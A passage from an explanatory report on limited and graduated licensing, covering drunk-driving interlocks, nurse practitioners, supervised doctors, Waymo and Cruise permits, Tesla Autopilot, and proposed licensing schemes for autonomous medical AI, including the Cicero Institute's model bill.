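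0.40 × 0.42 × 0.75 ≈ 0.13

This is about half the reported effect, and it is a high estimate, because many of the earlier offenses are old and any interlock would have been removed long ago. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the laws may also deter people who have never been convicted. States may have adopted other measures against drunk driving at the same time.

An earlier version of the analysis, with fewer years of data, estimated the effect of the broadest laws at 16%, and a separate study cited by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department registry, estimated it at 15%. The laws probably save lives, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

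### Restricted driving or none

Suspending a license does better on total crashes than restricting it. In a Quebec study reviewed by Elder and colleagues, first offenders with ignition interlocks crashed at 3.6 times the rate of those with suspended licenses, and repeat offenders at 2.2 times. Among first offenders, single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, were about as common with interlocks as with suspension. Among repeat offenders, they were about half as common with interlocks, but the numbers were too small to be sure.

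Two California DMV studies found the same trade-off. In the older one, second offenders who had a restricted license and attended a treatment program had fewer convictions for serious offenses such as drunk driving than those with suspended licenses, but more crashes. The later one, an evaluation of an interlock pilot, found less repeat drunk driving in some groups but more crashes among first offenders in the pilot counties.

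Interlock users probably crash more because they can drive legally and so drive more than suspended drivers, though many suspended drivers still drive illegally. An evaluation of an earlier California program found that interlock users crashed about as often as the general public. A state that accepts this risk from ordinary drivers has little reason to count the extra crashes against the interlock. If the state instead wants the fewest crashes among these offenders, suspension looks better.

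### Nurse practitioners

Professional licenses limit people who have done nothing wrong. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with graduate training who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. US states differ in what they let nurse practitioners do without a doctor. Li, Tahashilder and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Patient Outcomes Across Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Levels*, distinguish restricted practice, reduced practice, full authority after a transition period (a graduated license), and full authority from the start.

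The evidence on access favors a wide scope of practice. *Practice pathways, education, and regulation influencing nurse practitioners' decision*, a review of 79 publications, describes an analysis in which poor patients had better access to primary care in states with full practice authority. The evidence on costs is less clear. *Barriers to Practice and the Impact on Health Care* cites a 2013 study in which prices fell slightly but people used more care, so the effect on total spending was inconclusive. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that stricter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3% to 16%. It found little change in infant mortality or malpractice premiums, although neither measure would reveal a modest decline in the quality of checkups.

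The best studies of quality compare nurses with doctors. In *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians* (2000), Mundinger, Kane and colleagues randomly assigned 1,316 patients to a nurse practitioner or a doctor. The nurses had the same authority as the doctors, and after six months the two groups of patients were about equally healthy. However, six months of primary care is a fairly easy test, because serious mistakes are rare and can take years to show.

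*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) studied 44 emergency departments in the US veterans' health system, where nurse practitioners could work independently. Patients who arrived when more nurse practitioners were on duty were more likely to see one, however ill they were, which let the researchers separate the clinician's effect from the patient's condition. Nurse practitioners kept patients 11% longer than physicians did, and their patients had 20% more preventable hospital admissions within 30 days. But individuals within each profession differed from one another by more than the average gap between the two professions.

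A simple comparison could mislead in either direction. Clinics often send the sickest patients to doctors, which makes nurses' results look better. States short of doctors have more reason to widen nurses' scope, and their residents may already be in worse health, which would make wider scope look worse than it is. The two stronger studies suggest that the right scope depends on the task, because the case for independent practice is better in routine primary care than in emergencies.

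### Doctors under supervision

New medical graduates in Britain hold provisional registration, which lets them work only in approved first-year posts. Almost every country has a similar stage, so researchers have few unsupervised beginners to compare with supervised ones. They can vary the amount of supervision instead. In *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors* (2018), Finn and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 22 senior doctors at a Boston hospital. The senior doctors either joined the trainees' daily rounds or stayed available if needed. There were 91 errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 108 with less supervision, a difference that could easily be chance. Junior trainees also spoke less when the senior doctor was there. The trial compared two levels of supervision, so it provides little evidence about removing supervision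 altogether.

Doctors trained abroad provide another test. *Quality of care delivered by general internists in US hospitals who graduated from foreign versus US medical schools* (Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues, 2017) examined 1.2 million hospital admissions of older Americans. After adjustment, 11.2% of the foreign graduates' patients died within 30 days, compared with 11.6% of the US graduates' patients. The foreign graduates had passed American exams, won a competitive residency and trained under supervision for years. The result could reflect that training or the selection of very good doctors.

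The figures are less reassuring in Australia, which has relied on overseas doctors to fill posts in areas short of doctors. Elkin, Spittal and Studdert (2012) found that in two states, doctors trained abroad had 24% higher odds of a complaint and 41% higher odds of an adverse disciplinary finding. The risk varied widely by country of training, and complaints also depend on how well patient and doctor understand each other. In 2023 Tennessee passed a law allowing some foreign-trained doctors to practice under supervision without repeating a residency. The American mortality figures are weak support for that law, because residency is the step it lets these doctors skip.

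### Do licenses protect incumbents?

A former communications regulator, writing for Brookings, objects that a license for AI would enrich the companies that get one. He says that broadcast licenses originally came with duties to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but that companies used the economic power their licenses gave them to gain political power, and persuaded the government to weaken or drop those duties. He would prefer standards that apply to everyone, such as the limits on radio emissions that Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy, had to meet even though nobody needed a broadcasting license to make it.

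Occupational licensing is a closer comparison for AI than radio licensing, because anyone who meets an occupation's standard can usually enter. Radio regulators have to turn some applicants away because two stations cannot share a frequency, but an AI license need not have a cap on numbers. Research on occupational licensing supports part of the objection. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, compared workers on either side of US state borders and estimated that licensing cuts the number of people in an occupation by 17% to 27%. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, examined new US Air Force recruits and found that those from states with tougher rules for dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dental prices were higher in those states.

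Licensing sometimes improves quality. Anderson, Brown and colleagues estimated in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020) that maternal deaths fell by roughly 7% when American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century. Many midwives then had no formal training, so even a basic standard could exclude dangerous ones. Stricter rules for dentists have less room to improve quality, because dentists already have years of training.

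The nurse practitioner studies show that a limited license is most open to abuse by competitors who gain from a narrow scope. Restricting what nurse practitioners may do sends paying work to doctors, and doctors' associations have long lobbied against loosening the restrictions. Competitors of a narrowly licensed AI product would have the same motive to keep its license narrow, which is a reason to keep them from deciding its scope and to require evidence for the particular task from whoever wants a limit. It is a weaker argument against having limits, since the emergency department results suggest that some are justified.

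### Who imposes the limit

The Maryland trial comes close to a direct comparison of an imposed limit with a promised one, and the imposed limit worked much better. But an interlock controls only one car, and it is up to the driver to have it fitted and not to drive other people's cars. Some states also grant hardship licenses, which allow driving only to and from work or in similar circumstances, and not all of them require an interlock, according to IIHS's *Mandating ignition interlocks* (2026). Like California's exceptions for young drivers, that limit is based on the purpose of the trip, so compliance depends largely on the driver's honesty.

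In medicine, other people enforce many of the limits on a clinician. A pharmacist can refuse a prescription that a nurse had no authority to write, and a British hospital will not give a provisionally registered doctor a consultant's job. But a clinician who goes beyond their competence during a consultation may be the only person who knows.

The hypothetical bookkeeping agent's license has both kinds of limit. The bank can enforce the $500 cap, but it cannot stop the firm from running a second, unlicensed agent on another account, just as an interlock cannot stop a driver from borrowing a car without one.

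## How are self-driving cars authorized for limited conditions?

A self-driving car can check the time, its speed and its position on a map, so its maker can build many of the license's limits into the car. A night curfew for teenage drivers, by contrast, depends on parents and police, because an ordinary car will start at any hour. A self-driving car's limits describe its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. For example, a company might design a car for dry city streets in daylight and program it not to drive itself in any other conditions.

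SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the car drives itself within its domain, meaning the conditions it is designed for, but a person must be ready to take over when asked. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within its domain, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, covers only Levels 3 to 5.

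### Waymo's permit in 2018 and 2026

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, got its first California permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel in October 2018. The table compares that permit's limits, as reported in Route Fifty's *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (2018), with those in Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026). The description of the 2026 area comes from CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

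| | Driverless testing, 2018 | Public service, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Mountain View, Sunnyvale, Los Altos and Palo Alto | The whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California |
| Roads | Streets and highways | All types, including rural roads and parking lots; no freeways since November 11, 2026 |
| Speed limits | Up to 65 mph | Any |
| Weather | Bad weather allowed | All rain and fog, but no driverless trips with widespread snow or ice on the road |
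| Hours | Any | Any |
| Safety driver | Not required | Not required |
| Paying passengers | No | Yes, under a second permit |

If a Waymo car meets conditions outside its limits, it should come to a stable stop, which the rules call a minimal risk condition. If a trained driver is on board, the car also alerts them, and they may take over and continue the trip. Stopping can still cause problems. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled in the streets and added to the congestion.

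The permit sets the outer limits, and Waymo can choose narrower ones from day to day. In May 2026 it suspended service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather, after some of its cars drove into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). Other companies have started with much smaller domains. An older California DMV list, *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, shows that WeRide could test only in San Jose and Santa Clara, by day, at up to 50 mph and in nothing worse than light rain or similar weather.

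### From a safety driver to paying passengers

In California, a company first gets a permit to test cars with a trained driver in the driver's seat. This driver watches the road and must be able to take control at once. Members of the public may ride along, but the company may not charge them.

To test without a safety driver, the company must first complete 50,000 miles of self-driving with one, spread across the roads and conditions where it plans to operate. It must report crashes, hard braking and system failures, and tell local authorities which roads it will use and when. It must also have a communication link to the car, and staff who can answer emergency crews within 30 seconds.

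Opening a driverless service to the public requires a deployment permit and another 50,000 miles of driving, this time without a safety driver. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles at each stage (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Fifty thousand miles is about what an average American drives in four years, far too little to measure how often a car would be in a serious crash.

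The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the case must cover the software, hardware, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company must also certify that its cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the stated domain. The DMV decides whether the evidence is good enough. Lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech point out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the agency a lot of discretion.

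To carry passengers, a company with a DMV deployment permit also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers such as limousine firms. Companies may charge for rides in the CPUC's deployment programs but not in its pilot programs. Applicants for driverless deployment submit a passenger safety plan, and the commissioners vote on the application. According to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision that also summarizes the existing rules, a company automatically loses its CPUC authority if the DMV suspends or revokes its DMV permit.

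To widen the domain, the company goes back to the DMV with an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles. It needs approval to add an area, a road type or a vehicle model, to change its hours, to remove a weather restriction, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. The list does not include new driving software that leaves those limits unchanged, and the company must certify that it will update the software when safety requires it. The invented bookkeeping agent's license is stricter because it lapses whenever the supplier changes the model. California's approach gets safety fixes onto the road quickly, but the software on the road may differ a good deal from the version the DMV assessed.

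### Waymo's expansion and crash record

Waymo had tested with safety drivers for about four years before it received its driverless permit in 2018. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) authorized Waymo and a rival, Cruise, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The DMV approved a larger operating domain for Waymo in January 2024, which included parts of Los Angeles, and approved another expansion in March 2025.

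The largest expansion of Waymo's permitted area came on November 21, 2025. Until then, Waymo could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, and in Southern California mainly within the city of Los Angeles. After the expansion, it still needed the California Public Utilities Commission to approve its passenger safety plan for the new area. The commission did so in August 2026, nearly nine months later, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026). The same step had taken about six weeks for the March 2025 expansion.

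Waymo sometimes operated more cautiously than its permits required. It was allowed to test driverless cars on 65 mph roads from 2018, but it did not open freeway trips to the public until November 2025.

Waymo's crash record on city streets is very good. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (November 2026). Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo explained the method in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They divided the number of crashes Waymo had to report to the federal government by the miles driven. For human drivers, they used police crash records and mileage estimates from the same cities, adjusted for where Waymo drives and for unreported injury crashes. They found that Waymo had 85% fewer crashes involving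 a suspected serious injury or a death than human drivers.

The comparison is per mile and on similar roads, so it avoids the main problem with the studies of teenage drivers, whose crashes fell partly because they drove less. But Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and the adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not prove that Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car. Deaths are too rare to compare over this distance, since at the usual US rate human drivers would have fewer than one on average. Still, these problems seem too small to fully explain a gap of 80% or more in injury crashes.

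The 2025 paper covered only surface streets, so it provides little evidence about freeways, where Waymo soon had trouble.

### The freeway ban

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past ramp closure signs and into closed freeway work zones. After 13 such incidents, Waymo stopped using freeways and recalled about 4,000 cars for a software update, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It resumed freeway trips later that year.

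The fix did not work. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways outside California as well.

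Waymo said that the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The DMV can restrict a permit before any collision or injury occurs if there is a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it could finish investigating. The company can ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

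The DMV removed freeways from Waymo's permit but let its city service continue. It could also have cut the size of the fleet, shortened its hours or put safety drivers back in the cars. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained drivers, so it is back at the first stage of the permit process there. To resume driverless freeway trips, it has to convince the DMV that its cars reliably detect work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Under an all-or-nothing approval, a regulator could only revoke the permit, and it might hesitate to shut down a service that is otherwise safer than human drivers.

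### Cruise

The case of Cruise, which General Motors owned, shows what happens when a regulator cannot trust a company's account of its cars. A week after the CPUC's vote in August 2023, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the agency's investigation, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

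On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so the car moved again and dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

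Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video, but that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud to the DMV, and the company left it out of its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

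The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing the safety of the cars and the misrepresentation, and the CPUC suspended its passenger permit. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Within days it stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff.

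Losing its permits, along with the trust of regulators and the public, hurt Cruise far more than the fines, which were small for a company of its size. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the CPUC and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

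The Cruise car was inside its operational design domain throughout, on a permitted street at a permitted hour. It pulled over after the crash, which is usually sensible. A tighter domain would have helped only if it had kept the car off that street. Limiting where a system operates reduces the number of situations it encounters, but doesn't ensure that it will handle a rare one well.

The current rules let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. They also require a recorder that keeps sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, although Cruise failed to disclose something that happened after the collision. The DMV can demand more information and suspend a company that does not reply, but it must already know enough about what happened to make the request.

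### Driver assistance outside its domain

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the person in the driver's seat remains responsible for driving. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, was intended mainly for highways with ramps and no cross traffic, but for years drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue binding rules, asked carmakers in 2017 to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in Florida in almost the same way. Tesla told the board that such limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where the system is suitable.

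NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. The software update added warnings and made it easier to lose access to Autosteer after repeated inattention, but it did not confine the feature to suitable highways. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. It closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it.

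Later cases concern Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires supervision. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. These crashes again raised the question of whether the system detects conditions it cannot handle. In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, into running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. In December 2025 the California DMV found that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was misleading.

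A Level 2 system could enforce its own domain. General Motors' Super Cruise, a Level 2 system, works only on roads the company has mapped for it. California requires cars that can drive themselves to enforce their domains, but not cars that need constant supervision. The distinction makes some sense in theory, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to notice when the road becomes unsuitable. But a system that works well most of the time gives people a reason to stop watching, and they may then fail to notice when they have left its domain.

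### Europe and Britain

In Europe, a carmaker must get type approval before selling a model, by showing an authority that the design meets a common standard. The standard can include the conditions in which the car may drive itself. United Nations Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, first allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. Every maker starts from the same conditions, which is simpler than California's case-by-case approach but less flexible for a robotaxi company that wants to add one city at a time.

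Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines the two approaches. A vehicle first needs technical approval. Each self-driving feature then needs a separate authorization, which states where and in what circumstances the feature may operate. A named company is responsible for how the car drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives while the feature is on. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

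### Limits a machine can check

Limited authorization suits driving because most of the boundaries are physical. A car can check its position against a map and its speed against a speed limit before it acts. Emergency officials can also change the boundary during a trip. Under the 2026 rules, they can send a company the location of a fire, for example, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

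Outsiders can also see many breaches. Another motorist filmed the Waymo car trying to pass the highway patrol, and anyone can see a robotaxi on a freeway where it isn't allowed. Outsiders can't spot the bookkeeping agent's breaches this way, because a payment on a forged timber invoice may look just like a payment on a genuine one.

Some of a car's limits are harder to check than others. A city's boundary is fixed, but a road crew can close a lane overnight, and the car's existing map will not show the closure. The car then has to recognize the cones and signs itself, which Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do.

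## What would a license for medical AI permit?

The limits on a medical AI system are harder to check than those on a robotaxi, which can check whether a street is on its map before turning into it. Many of the medical system's limits depend on what is wrong with the patient. If a patient is tired, a system licensed for minor complaints can't determine at the start of the visit whether the cause is poor sleep or heart failure, because finding the cause is part of its job.

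### Why device approval fits poorly

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI under a framework called software as a medical device, which works best for a tool that one company makes for one narrow task, such as classifying high-risk lung lesions. By 2025, the agency had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposed licensing AI systems much as states license clinicians.

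A generative model can interpret lab results, suggest antibiotic doses and answer patients' questions, so its maker can't easily state one intended use for the FDA to assess. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that responsibility is also harder to assign, because several companies may have built and modified the model. A hospital could end up with a product that no company has tested as a whole.

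A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. Bressman and colleagues thought independent practice might still be "a stretch", although Utah has since let the company Doctronic try automated prescription renewals. The Bressman scheme would set the amount of supervision separately for each task a system performs.

### Exams, a residency and local approval

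Under this scheme, an AI system would go through roughly the same stages as a doctor or nurse practitioner. It would first take "AI national board examinations", which would test each skill it is meant to have. It would then work under supervision in selected health systems with AI expertise, in a pilot that Bressman and colleagues compare to a medical residency. The developer would get a license for the base model, according to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, and the licensing authority would define the model's scope of practice.

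A medical AI system would need local approval as well as a license. Each health system's AI governance committee would choose which licensed functions to allow, much as hospitals decide which procedures a particular surgeon may perform. The committee could withdraw a function, or switch the model off, if local results fell below a set threshold.

Every year the developer would rerun an updated set of tests and report clinical results to a licensing board. The board would handle complaints and keep a public database of disciplined models. It could put a system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke the license. Bressman and colleagues would prefer a federal board. Failing that, the FDA could assess systems before release and state medical boards could discipline them, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states.

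The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for harm if the license is restricted or the function is high-risk. As a system gains autonomy over lower-risk functions, liability would move to the developer. This makes sense because a clinician cannot prevent an error they never see. But it also gives the developer a reason to keep a clinician nominally in charge, since the clinician and the institution would then be liable for mistakes.

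In a friendly but cautious reply in the journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the proposal "a clever thought experiment". They liked its flexibility, partly because generative models can make mistakes that resemble human ones, such as lapses in judgment. They would leave single-purpose tools under the existing rules. They also thought a central regulator would probably still have to check each model for its particular dangers before use, and they were unsure whether a licensing body could develop the necessary expertise. A medical board that can judge a surgeon's misconduct may not know why a model changed its answers after an update.

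### One model in one clinic

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, published in JAMA in April 2026 by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, endorses licensing and applies it to systems that plan and carry out tasks without human supervision. It calls for Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services. Developers' fees would pay for the office. Its certification would bind the states, though they would still make rules on matters such as supervision and enforcement.

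In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave the example of an AI system providing primary care at a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed the cases. It would get a license only after this trial, for a defined scope in that setting and a term of a year or two. The license might let it take medical histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.

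The exam requirement is probably the weakest part. Language models have done well on such questions since 2023, and exam questions supply the relevant facts, which a patient may leave out. Most of the useful evidence would have to come from the supervised cases.

There is better reason to tie a license to one setting. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction tool, as a warning that the good results a vendor reports may not hold for a hospital's own patients. But a system used in 40 clinics might then need 40 periods of supervised work. Bressman and colleagues avoid some of this repetition by combining a national license with local approval, but a rural clinic without doctors is unlikely to have a committee that can evaluate an AI model.

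Bergman also argues that AI has to do some of the work alone to close a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, because making existing doctors more productive won't be enough. But in his example the AI can't prescribe a new drug on its own, so the clinic would still need a clinician, perhaps a remote one, for every patient who needs one.

### The Clinical AI Services Act

The most detailed proposal is *The AI Clinical Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the institute, which is a policy group. The details here come from version 2.0 of the bill, published on August 17, 2026. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa that year. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) has posted a draft for its members to debate, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, which has the same license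 classes and the same voting rule for new restrictions.

The Act would license a company as a new type of healthcare provider. Each license has a class that describes the service:

- Class A covers clinical services that do not rely on FDA clearance.
- Class B covers services whose software the FDA has cleared or approved. Clearance for the specific use makes the company automatically eligible.
- Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring without diagnosis.

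Each license also has an autonomy level. Systems are exempt from licensing if they only provide information, or if they advise on preventive care or on chronic and non-critical conditions. L0 is for exempt systems whose operators want a license anyway, for example so that they can bill for the service. L1 covers advice about critical or time-sensitive conditions. At L2 the system can carry out a diagnosis or treatment under a human clinician who can intervene, and at L3 it can do so without anyone supervising each case.

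A new licensee normally spends at least two years on a provisional license in a regulatory sandbox, which temporarily waives some rules for a supervised trial. During that time, the state's licensing director may restrict the service to certain counties, cap the number of patients, limit the conditions it treats, or require a doctor to review a set number of cases. To get a full license, the company must show that its system performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human clinician in the same specialty.

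A licensed service may act only within its class and autonomy level, and it must follow the technical specifications and intended use that the company filed with the state. It may not prescribe controlled substances, such as opioids, at any level. The company must report the service's performance every year, and the director may suspend the license if it gets worse.

Other clauses loosen those limits, especially the "high-need" exemption. Limits on geography, patient numbers or sites do not apply to a consenting patient who meets any one of six criteria and has a physician's referral or attestation. The criteria include living in an area short of health professionals, having multiple chronic conditions, and being unable to see a suitable clinician soon enough. Tens of millions of Americans would qualify. The Act doesn't require the physician to be independent of the company. The exemption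 keeps the limits on conditions and the requirements for a doctor's review, so it mainly allows the system to be used on more patients in more places. But a cap on patients is meant to limit harm from undiscovered errors, and the exemption lifts it for many of the people those errors could hurt most.

The director has 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if it needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the company automatically gets only a provisional license, provided it swears that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. This license lasts at most 90 days and ends sooner if the director makes a decision. Fully autonomous services are eligible, however, so an understaffed agency could let one start treating patients before anyone had finished assessing it.

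The provisional period can also last less than two years. A company may apply for a full license early, and the Act sets no minimum time before the director can grant one. The director must generally recognize a full license from another state with similar rules, without a new provisional period, unless that state's system is "materially less protective" of patients. Companies would therefore have a reason to apply first in the state where approval was easiest.

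Tightening the rules would be much harder. Any general rule that materially restricts what these companies may do needs six votes from a nine-member advisory board, whose members the governor can dismiss at will. Loosening a rule requires no such vote. The director must also show that a restrictive rule is the least restrictive way to address a documented risk. The director can still restrict an individual provisional license without asking the board, so this clause hinders limits on the whole industry more than limits in the sandbox.

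The Cicero Institute defends the voting rule as protection against doctors who want to keep out competitors. The history of nurse practitioners makes that a reasonable worry. But the Act also reverses the usual burden of proof in licensing by presuming that AI services within its scope are authorized unless someone identifies a specific risk backed by data.

Changes to the underlying model are another gap. A company must keep a record of every version of its system for two years so that auditors can reconstruct a decision. The Act exempts components the company can't access, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. For many products, that would exempt the part that does most of the reasoning. The Act also doesn't expressly require a new license for a new model, although a model that no longer matched the filed specifications would arguably be out of scope.

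Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes version 2.1 of the Act, from September 25, which keeps the 90-day deadline and the two-thirds vote. It contrasts the Act with a framework from the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors. The AMA uses "licensure" to mean permission for an AI system to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine", so the license covers a function of the system. The Act instead gives the company the standing of a provider, with a duty of care to its patients.

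### One patient's visit

Suppose Ruth is 61, has diabetes and high blood pressure, and lives in a county with too few doctors. Her blood pressure has stayed high on her current drug. During a visit, she mentions that her chest feels tight when she climbs stairs.

In the table's hypothetical case, the AI system is licensed under Bressman's scheme to take histories and, under supervision, to adjust blood pressure drugs. Under Bergman's scheme, its license has the scope given in his example. Under the Act, the company has a provisional Class A license at level L3, limited to chronic conditions and 500 patients, and it has already reached the patient limit.

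| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Clinical AI Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Ruth use it? | Yes, if her health system has approved these functions | Yes, if the license covers her clinic | Yes, despite the cap, with her consent and a physician's attestation |
| Who changes her drug? | The AI proposes a change and a clinician approves it | The AI recommends a change and a clinician prescribes it | The AI prescribes it |
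| Who deals with her chest? | A clinician | A clinician, after the AI hands over the case | A clinician, if the AI recognizes that the problem may not be chronic |
| Who answers if the new drug harms her? | The supervising clinician and the institution | The clinic has responsibility for checking and monitoring the system | The company, with capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering |

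Ruth gets her new prescription fastest under the Act, which could matter if the nearest doctor can't see her for weeks. The cap on damages would not apply to gross negligence. The doctor the company names as medical director would not be liable just for holding that position.

In every column, Ruth's safety depends on the AI noticing that the remark about the stairs could mean heart disease. If it treats the tightness as a minor complaint, it will stay within its scope as it understands it. The Act classifies a condition by the information reasonably available at the time, so a later diagnosis of heart disease would not by itself show that the company had broken the limit. That rule is fair to a careful clinician, but the information available during Ruth's visit depends on what the AI asks.

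### Whether a supervising doctor helps

Bressman and Bergman both begin with human review, and the Act lets a state require it. Texas already requires such review. Since September 2025, its practitioners have been allowed to use AI for diagnosis or treatment only if they personally review everything it produces before making a clinical decision, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*.

In August 2026 Emanuel argued in JAMA that such supervision could come to harm patients. His co-authors were Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow, and Vinod and Neal Khosla, both investors and executives. They argued that once AI alone is reliably better than doctors alone, a doctor who corrects it will tend to make the results worse. They predicted that autonomous AI would probably be ready for some real medical tasks by 2030.

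The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let *e* be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and *s* the share of correct recommendations that the doctor spoils. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

A doctor supervising a medical AI might correct half of its errors and spoil 3% of its correct recommendations. If the AI is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, the doctor fixes 100 and spoils 24, so the total falls from 200 errors to 124. If the AI is wrong in only 20 cases, the doctor fixes 10 and spoils about 29, so the total rises from 20 errors to 39. This count treats all errors as equally serious, but a doctor who catches the few fatal ones might be worth having even if the total rises.

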